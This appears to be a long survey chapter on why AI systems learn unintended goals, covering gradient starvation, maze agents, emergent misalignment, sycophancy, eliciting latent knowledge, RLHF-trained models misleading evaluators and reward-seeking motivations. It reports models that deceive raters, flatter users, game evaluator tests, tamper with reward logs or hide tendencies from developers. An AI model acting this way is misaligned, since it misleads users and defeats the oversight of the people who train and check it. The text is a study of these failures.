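Outside artificial data, a shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the right answer. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with that correlation. The measure can also miss a shortcut when there are several. In tests on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, a network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly, and the measure could not detect the slower one.

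### Features that crowd out others

In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous for seeming to do arithmetic. When his trainer asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof, guided by subtle signals that the trainer gave without knowing it. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) compares Hans to neural networks that pick up a superficial feature and never learn the one their designers had in mind. The paper argues that once a network has learned an easy feature, training puts very little pressure on it to learn anything else.

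Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where *m* is positive if the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence in the right answer. The example's effect on the network during training scales with 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when *m* is 0, and falls to about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller, once an easy feature has raised *m* to 5. The example may still contain other useful features, but the network now learns almost nothing about them from it.

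Pezeshki and colleagues call this *gradient starvation*, after the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the network. They say that feature *i* starves feature *j* if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where sᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and zⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature *j*. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the other. They prove that this happens in an idealised network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled.

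They also demonstrated it with a network that had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, and the network learned to use the horizontal position alone. Neither longer training nor several standard ways of preventing overfitting changed this. A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, led it to use both positions.

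An earlier paper, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), introduced the term and illustrated it with pictures of cats and dogs. The researchers altered the training pictures so that light intensity distinguished the two animals. The whiskers and outlines were still there, but the network did not learn to use them. It was then tested on unaltered pictures.

Starvation can be useful if the dominant feature is as reliable after training as it was before, because ignoring weaker features keeps the network from learning accidental patterns. It is dangerous when the dominant feature is a proxy. The theorem applies to classifiers and not directly to RL, but a similar pattern appears in agents that learn one goal after another.

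### What earlier training leaves behind

Developers usually train large AI systems in several stages, so a system may already have goals from an earlier stage when it starts training on a new objective. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents small enough to train by the hundred. Each agent moved through randomly generated mazes on an 8×8 grid, which it saw as an image. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

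The goal was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a different red or black object. They left out blue in the second stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

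For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between two objects, so their choices might have been erratic.

They were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted chance of choosing A over B is

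1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points, for instance, corresponds to a 76% chance. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the rest. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over almost 300 agents, including 190 from a second set of experiments in which some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

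On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond was an exception to the average, strongly preferring red things and only weakly preferring diamonds. Koch and colleagues' agent, which chose a yellow star over a red gem, also followed colour. It seems safer to conclude that particular colours and shapes differ in salience than that networks in general prefer colour or shape.

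Agents retained preferences from earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had helped it in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably, but Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the two goals shared no features.

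The training records suggest a reason. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. In some cases it did not drop at all, because the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features. An agent that heads for anything red will reach a red cross even if it doesn't pursue crosses, so it has little left to learn. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

### Predicting a goal from its training history

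Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The agents' networks have 4.8 million adjustable numbers, but the method replaces each network with 10 numbers, written **w**, and simulates how training would change them.

If **φ** lists an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others, the object's value is

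v = **φ** · S**w**,

and the simulated agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The matrix S represents salience. It determines how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature also raises or lowers the value of another. In each stage, the simulation adjusts **w** to make the agent more likely to reach the current goal. A further term, with weight τ, keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, so the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The result of a stage without distractors is approximately

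**w** = **w**₀ + [(1/τ − **φ** · S**w**₀) / ‖Sᵀ**φ**‖²] Sᵀ**φ**,

where **w**₀ is what the previous stage left behind. The part in round brackets is how far the goal's value falls short of the target. Training makes up this shortfall and no more, and the most salient features receive the largest shares.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces the behaviour described above. In it, all values start at zero and training on one feature never affects another. Brown and Young's fit gives a target value of about 1.43 and strengths of about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds.

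| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.80 because it is red. The second stage therefore adds only 0.63, split between red and crosses. Crosses end at 0.42 instead of 0.95, while diamonds keep all their value. In the opposite order, crosses keep their 0.95 and diamonds end lower.

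Brown and Young point out that this resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning in animals, which predicts an effect called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a light signals food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

The full method has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing every outcome with equal probability. No method that adds up the values of separate features could have had an error below 0.125, even with settings tailored to each agent. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, which confirms that earlier stages matter. The method also worked reasonably well on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better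 than the alternatives did.

The order of the stages mattered less than the individual cases suggest. A version that ignored order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full method. The method also directly predicted which object an agent would favour, and was right for 87.7% of the pairs with a clear favourite. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object.

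Brown and Young trained each agent only once, using the same type of network, the same learning algorithm and the same kind of maze for all of them. They mention research suggesting that much longer training could reduce the influence of salience and of early goals. The additive formula suits objects defined only by colour and shape. It would suit a goal such as honesty less well if the value of its parts depends on how they combine.

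### Narrow lessons and broad ones in language models

After a large language model's long initial training, developers can *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. These examples can also fit more than one lesson. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

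The examples fit both a narrow lesson, such as "write insecure code", and a broad one, such as "do harm". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that language models reach the broad lesson much more easily, although the narrow one looks simpler to a person because it stays closer to the examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they based this finding on measures of efficiency and stability.

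Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. If a schedule had taught only the narrow lesson, its model would have fitted the training data at least as well as another schedule's model and behaved better elsewhere. The researchers found no meaningful difference like this, and the small gaps they saw shrank as they tested more questions. The result agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and another training method might still find the narrow solution.

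Some of the broad misbehaviour may come from losing earlier safety training rather than from learning to do harm. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers produced a lesser degree of it. Good answers do not teach a model to do harm, so a likelier explanation is that further training of any kind weakens the effects of safety training. On the two larger sets of test questions, the misaligned models' scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with the same models' scores before any safety training, so early training seems to have a lasting effect, as it did in the maze agents.

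### How broad is the broad lesson?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful examples misbehaved more on some kinds of question than on others. If the models had simply learned to do harm, they should have misbehaved about equally on all of them. The researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 questions from real users. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each original model's internal activity on the training examples and the test questions. The closer a question's activity was to the average for the training examples, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

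The correlation is probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result, and both choices tend to raise a correlation. In the three advice datasets, the questions closest to the training examples were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. That was not true of the insecure code dataset, where the pattern still held.

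The form of the training examples matters as well as their content. In one dataset, a user asks what music the model likes, and the model answers that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues rewrote this exchange as a request for a programming function that returns the same sentence. They similarly rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. The usual test questions are conversational, so this result fits the idea that training generalizes most easily to situations that resemble it.

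Li and colleagues use these results to dispute a popular explanation that the model takes on an evil persona. When they instructed unmodified models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the average is weak evidence that distance and harmfulness are unrelated in models told to be evil. A second test provides stronger evidence. Researchers had previously found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that they could remove to improve behaviour. For a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

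These findings are consistent with the claim that the broad lesson is easier to learn. A model can learn to be harmful on many subjects more easily than on just one, and still be less harmful on subjects far from its training. But the findings are evidence against describing what it learned as a single general goal.

Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse,

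Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

where r and r′ are the rates of misbehaviour before and after. A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost more than six percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuning method adjusted only some parts of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may have limited what it could learn.

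Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can also have learned different things. Most studies report a single rate, based on the eight questions from the original work on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions but had become more discriminatory.

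Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples reversed this. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, so safe behavior seemed remarkably easy to learn and hard to remove. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

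## Why might a system learn what people will approve instead of what is true?

When people supply the labels, a system could learn to give either true answers or answers that its labellers will accept. Both goals produce the same answers whenever the labellers are right. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021).

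Christiano imagines training one AI system to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The trainers use only questions that people can answer reliably, and hope the system will then answer harder ones. For instance, if the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, they want it to tell them about the merger.

The *intended policy* is to answer honestly, by translating what the system's model of the world contains into ordinary language. The *instrumental policy* is to give whatever answer scores well in training, for instance by predicting what a human would say. Christiano describes both honest answering and predicting human answers as natural for the AI to learn, and he worries that training may not favour the honest one.

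His follow-up post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, gives an example in which the two policies give different answers. A system watches video of the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next. If its world model correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, a system following the intended policy reports this when asked. Under the instrumental policy, it predicts what the labellers would write, so it answers that nothing is wrong if the blackmailer can deceive them.

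### Two advantages of the instrumental policy

Christiano gives two reasons why training may produce the instrumental policy, one of which is that labellers make mistakes. An honest system loses points when its answer differs from a mistaken label, while a system that predicts what people will say can predict the mistake. Suppose the honest system assigns each mistaken label a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other system assigns it a probability near 1. Each mistake then puts the honest system about 10 bits behind, and each bit halves the odds that training selects it. Even if the learner started with a bias of 9,000 bits towards honesty, 900 predictable mistakes would cancel it.

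The other reason applies even if every label is right. A system that predicts the world well already has a model of the people in it, which it can reuse to predict their answers. To answer honestly, it may need new machinery to translate its world model into language. Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers. The world model takes about a trillion bits to describe. Finding "what the human will answer" inside it takes another 1,000 bits, while the rules for honest translation take 10,000.

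- Instrumental policy: N + 1,000 bits
- Intended policy: N + 10,000 bits

The trillion bits appear in both totals, so they don't affect the choice. A learner that strictly prefers shorter descriptions will choose the instrumental policy, because its total is 9,000 bits shorter.

The calculation assumes that the learner selects for short descriptions, and that the system models people well for other reasons. It also assumes that the honest translation can't reuse much of the system's model of people, even though people know how to use language. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, questions the last assumption in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He thinks it very plausible that the translation could reuse enough to make the two policies about equally simple. But he says it could not if the system modeled people neuron by neuron, which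 would make their knowledge of language hard to extract, or if it modeled their language and their errors together, so that a translation copied from them would repeat the errors.

### Two outputs and two ways of labelling

Christiano's remedy starts by making honesty cheaper. The system gets two outputs, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers, and both use the same world model. The learner first fixes both outputs and half of the world model, which costs N/2 + 11,000 bits. It then fills in the rest, including how people behave, on the condition that the two outputs agree on the training questions. Very few of the possible descriptions of people would make them use language correctly. If the fraction is 1 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

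(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This removes the bias against honesty but doesn't create a bias towards it. To create one, Christiano adds a second way of labelling. In the simple process, a person in the scene answers the question. In the complex process, investigators also use camera footage, answers from many people and help from other AI systems. The designers collect a small dataset of questions that the simple process got right, and a larger one that adds some cases where the complex process showed that the simple process was wrong. The larger dataset might include a scene in which a blackmailed person gives a false answer, labelled with the true answer.

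The two outputs have to agree on the small dataset. The main output, which the designers will use, also has to fit the large dataset. A main output that predicts the simple process would fail on the added cases. Christiano supposes that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex process takes 2,000, and honest translation takes 10,000.

| Main output | Second output | Bits for both | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
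|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over N + 1,000 |

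The combination that needs the fewest resources has an honest main output, but Christiano calls the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic". The complex process has to be harder to predict than the simple one. He thinks this is most likely if the complex process uses AI systems about as large as the one being trained, because that system can't easily simulate them. The complex process must also give the honest answer throughout the large dataset.

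Hubinger objects to the agreement condition, not to the two ways of labelling. The condition lets a system impose almost any requirement on its world model using only the bits needed to describe that requirement. For example, a dishonest system could require that one part of each training input correctly predicts another part, which could determine most of the world model and save far more than 10,000 bits. An honest system could add the same requirement, but its world model would then already contain most of what it needs to know about language, so agreement between the outputs would save few additional bits and the honest translation would again require extra ones.

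Hubinger tried to repair this by making the outputs agree on all possible inputs instead of only on the training data. People can't answer every question, so the condition has to exempt questions they wouldn't understand. The learner can then save bits by modelling people who understand nothing, because the condition would never apply to them. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the repair.

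A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that many questions have no single honest answer. For example, the question of how to design a chair has many true answers, and the best one depends on what the person asking cares about. Hubinger replied that he would train the system on narrow questions and rely on it to generalise to open ones.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People and AI systems may also understand the world through different concepts. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, another follow-up post, represents an ideal human's answer to a question *q* as

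HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)).

The person sees observations ω, works out how likely each state of the world *s* is to have produced them, and answers on that basis. Even a perfect reasoner can be wrong if two very different states produce the same observations.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this into the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check. In the paper's example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake could look perfect. The predictor must have taken the fake into account to forecast the picture, so the designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions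 about it.

The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If the designers train the reporter only on cases that people understand, both kinds score perfectly.

Christiano and colleagues test each training method they propose by trying to describe a case in which it fails. In one proposal, one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels what really happened. The reporter could pass this test by simulating an observer who thinks of every trick a human might try, but it would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. Using AI assistants to improve people's understanding makes such tricks rarer, but some could remain.

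They also consider penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator need only be as complex as human thinking, however large the predictor is, but a direct translator may have to become more complex as the predictor grows. The penalty could therefore favour honesty in a small system but discourage it in a large one. A penalty on computing time seems more promising to them, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They found a possible counterexample to this penalty too, but could not rule out a dataset on which it would work.

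In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked on the problem, offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found a counterexample to each main type.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that depend on the predictor's state | Honest answers differ between a real diamond and a perfect fake | The reporter uses the state as a random seed to choose among stories that people would believe |
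| Penalise reporters that are useful for predicting people | A human simulator contains a model of people | The reporter contains a scrambled version of the model that is useless for other purposes |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | Honest answers contain useful information about the world | The reporter encodes information in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
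| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once a trick becomes too fast for the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, in which adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually larger predictors | Small updates may be enough to keep an honest reporter honest | The predictor may start using a very different method of prediction, and human simulation may be easier to add for it |

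The idea of training a series of reporters resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest. The counterexample doesn't show that this hope is mistaken, because the Center rejects a proposal if it can describe any plausible case in which the proposal fails, even an unlikely one. Most of the counterexamples also assume that human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation. They show that nobody has a method guaranteed to work in the worst case, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

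### Why a circuit for honesty may lose out

Predicting human answers can have an advantage over honesty even if both are equally simple. In *What Values May an AI Learn?* (January 2026), Skade considers a chatbot with three parts. One part proposes replies, another predicts how the user will respond, and a *critic* scores the proposals. People rate the chatbot's replies, and the critic learns to forecast the ratings from the internal activity of the part that predicts the user.

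The critic could develop a circuit for honesty, which lowers the score when a proposed reply differs from what the system believes. This circuit would help the critic predict ratings, because people give low ratings to statements they recognise as false. But it would predict badly whenever a user believed a falsehood or rejected a truth, and each such error would weaken it. A circuit that compared the reply with the user's beliefs would avoid those errors. It should be about as easy to learn, since the system already tracks those beliefs to predict the user's response.

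Suppose that, out of 100 replies, a user believes 90 true ones and 3 false ones, and rejects 5 false ones and 2 true ones. If ratings follow the user's opinion, the honesty circuit predicts 95 ratings correctly and the user-belief circuit predicts all 100. Skade expects the user-belief circuit to displace the honesty circuit or keep it from developing.

Skade advises readers to take this analysis "with a grain of salt", because a real critic would probably learn something messier than two separate circuits. The argument also depends on how often raters are wrong in ways the system can predict. If raters checked every reply thoroughly, the user-belief circuit would have hardly any advantage.

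Current language models also differ from Skade's chatbot. They have no separate critic that starts from scratch, and they first learn to reason from human text. Skade thinks this probably explains much of why they are mostly nice, but suspects it may matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave early experimental evidence that training on human approval can teach a model to win approval without being right. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other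 wrote programs.

Researchers trained models to answer reading questions and write programs. They tried two reward models for the reading questions. For the programs, they used a simpler reward, given when a program passed the two easiest tests and based on how people had tested code in a pilot study. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their output more often.

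| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought to try. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent about as much time on the outputs produced after RLHF as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so they were not putting in less effort.

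Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. But the study doesn't show that the models internally distinguished wrong answers from right ones. A small model could learn a persuasive style and use it for both. The researchers tried a *probe*, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance at detecting flawed code from the RLHF-trained model, though a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

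### How much do people reward agreement?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user when it should correct them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training can increase it. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a user's false belief earns Δ more reward than every reply that corrects it. If a fraction *p* of the model's replies agree before training, the fraction afterwards is

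*p*′ = *p*e^(βΔ) / (*p*e^(βΔ) + 1 − *p*),

where β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high reward. If the model agrees 20% of the time and βΔ is 1, its rate of agreement rises to 40%. If βΔ is 2, it rises to 65%. A model that agrees only 1% of the time rises to just 2.7% when βΔ is 1, so a model that is already sure of the facts changes much less. If corrections earn more reward than agreement, Δ is negative and the same training reduces sycophancy.

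Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

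People might prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's false belief. The second explanation matches the predictable labelling mistakes that Christiano describes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

A study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, suggests that human preferences favour agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used an automated grader to judge both how far replies agreed with users and whether the users' claims deserved agreement. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's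 HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In all three, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally.

The preference was often, but not always, strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore seems to depend a lot on who rates the replies and what the developers ask them to judge.

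Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even a dataset that rewards agreement only with true claims could teach a model to agree in general, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. Optimisation can also amplify a weak preference, so their results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. But the Bhattacharjee results make it harder to believe that people generally reward flattery over truth.

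Models can become more sycophantic without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. This fits Skade's argument, which predicts that models adjust their answers to what they infer about the user. However, an earlier conversation with a different person also increased inappropriate agreement, so the models may be responding partly to the social setting.

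### Do models know the truth that they leave out?

An answer that looks sycophantic may be a sincere mistake, so researchers need evidence of what the model would have answered without the user's influence. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares answers to the same question with and without a false belief expressed by the user. It distinguishes between right answers that become wrong and right answers that become uncertain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first records a model's own answers to science questions, then looks for cases where the model endorses a different answer that the user prefers.

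These comparisons show that a model could have given its original answer, but they don't show what happens inside it when it changes its answer to agree with the user. It may still represent the truth, or the user's statement may have changed its estimate, just as a person might reconsider if a professor disagreed with them.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes of a reasoning model's internal activity can indicate how strongly the model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, leans towards a user's wrong answer over the right one. In some models, the probes detected information that the wording of the reasoning didn't reveal, and the paper suggests that these models may be suppressing the correct answer. In Falcon-H1R, however, methods that used only the text did better than the probes. Detecting which way a model leans also doesn't establish that it is hiding a belief.

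A probe can also seem to detect dishonesty when it has only learned to detect agreement. To guard against this, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes conversations in which a professor is right and the model honestly agrees. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify these conversations, which make up 29% of the honest examples.

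All these tests use questions whose answers the researchers already know. In the diamond example, the reporter has to give answers that nobody can check, and a probe trained on human labels could itself learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true.

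## Does reinforcement learning teach models to seek reward itself?

A chatbot that repeats its users' mistaken beliefs has learned to please one kind of rater. A system could also learn the more general strategy of working out how its grader will score each task and doing whatever it believes will score best. This is called *reward-seeking*. The *grader* is whatever scores the system's output, such as a person, a set of automatic tests or another AI model.

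Reward-seeking differs from specification gaming, although a system can do both. Byrnes's health assistant might force its user to exercise because it aims at a high step count, without having any concept of reward. An assistant that aimed at reward might instead take over the computer that stores its reward, or it might give good advice because it expected good advice to score well. A reader raised cases like these in the comments on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post about how reward-seeking develops. Its author replied that a reward-seeker could behave very badly in a new situation, or perfectly well if it based its behavior on what a good grader would reward there.

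### Does reward have to become the goal?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that a system trained on reward need not come to want reward. He compares reward to a chisel. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it, and over many updates this shapes the system's habits. A cleaning robot might acquire a rule that makes it grab rubbish whenever its rubbish detector fires near the centre of its view. Each success strengthens the rule, but the rule does not refer to reward. A system could even earn maximum reward by using a memorised table of good actions for every training environment.

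Others think a capable model has a lot to gain from attending to its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call reward-seeking a "natural attractor", because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. The aim of scoring well applies to both collecting rubbish and programming, while a rule for grabbing rubbish is useless in programming. This argument requires a model intelligent enough to work out what the grader rewards, and a reward that it can infer. It also leaves out any penalty for time spent on the extra reasoning.

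These positions are largely compatible. Turner's argument shows that a system can score well without any concept of reward, and the reply shows that a system with that concept can also score well. Neither shows which kind of system training will produce.

### Motivations that cause their own reinforcement

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to compare the possibilities. They treat an AI system's decisions as the work of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions the system expects to lead to some result X. It can be as grand as wanting power or as small as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one. To predict which motivations a trained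 system will have, the model combines two things:

- how far acting on the motivation causes training to strengthen it (its *fitness*);
- how likely the motivation was to arise for other reasons (its *prior*).

Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal diagram to work out a motivation's fitness. In their example, a coding agent earns a reward equal to the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Higher reward gives the motivations behind the agent's actions more influence over the finished system. One can then place a candidate motivation on the diagram and check whether pursuing it would tend to raise the reward.

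Training can strengthen a motivation even if its goal doesn't cause reinforcement. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward, so training strengthens the motivation. If it learns to edit the file directly, the logged number rises but the real reward doesn't, so this no longer happens. The effect of training on the motivation therefore depends on what the agent can do.

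### Three families that score full marks

Three kinds of motivation have the highest possible fitness in this simple diagram. One kind, *fitness-seekers*, aims at reinforcement itself or something very close to it. Examples include reward-seekers and *influence-seekers*, which care about how much influence they will have once deployed. If developers truthfully offered a high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew they would then try to remove this tendency, while an influence-seeker would refuse to avoid giving itself away. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that there is no special reason to expect reward-seekers over other fitness-seekers, so a test for reward-seeking could miss the others.

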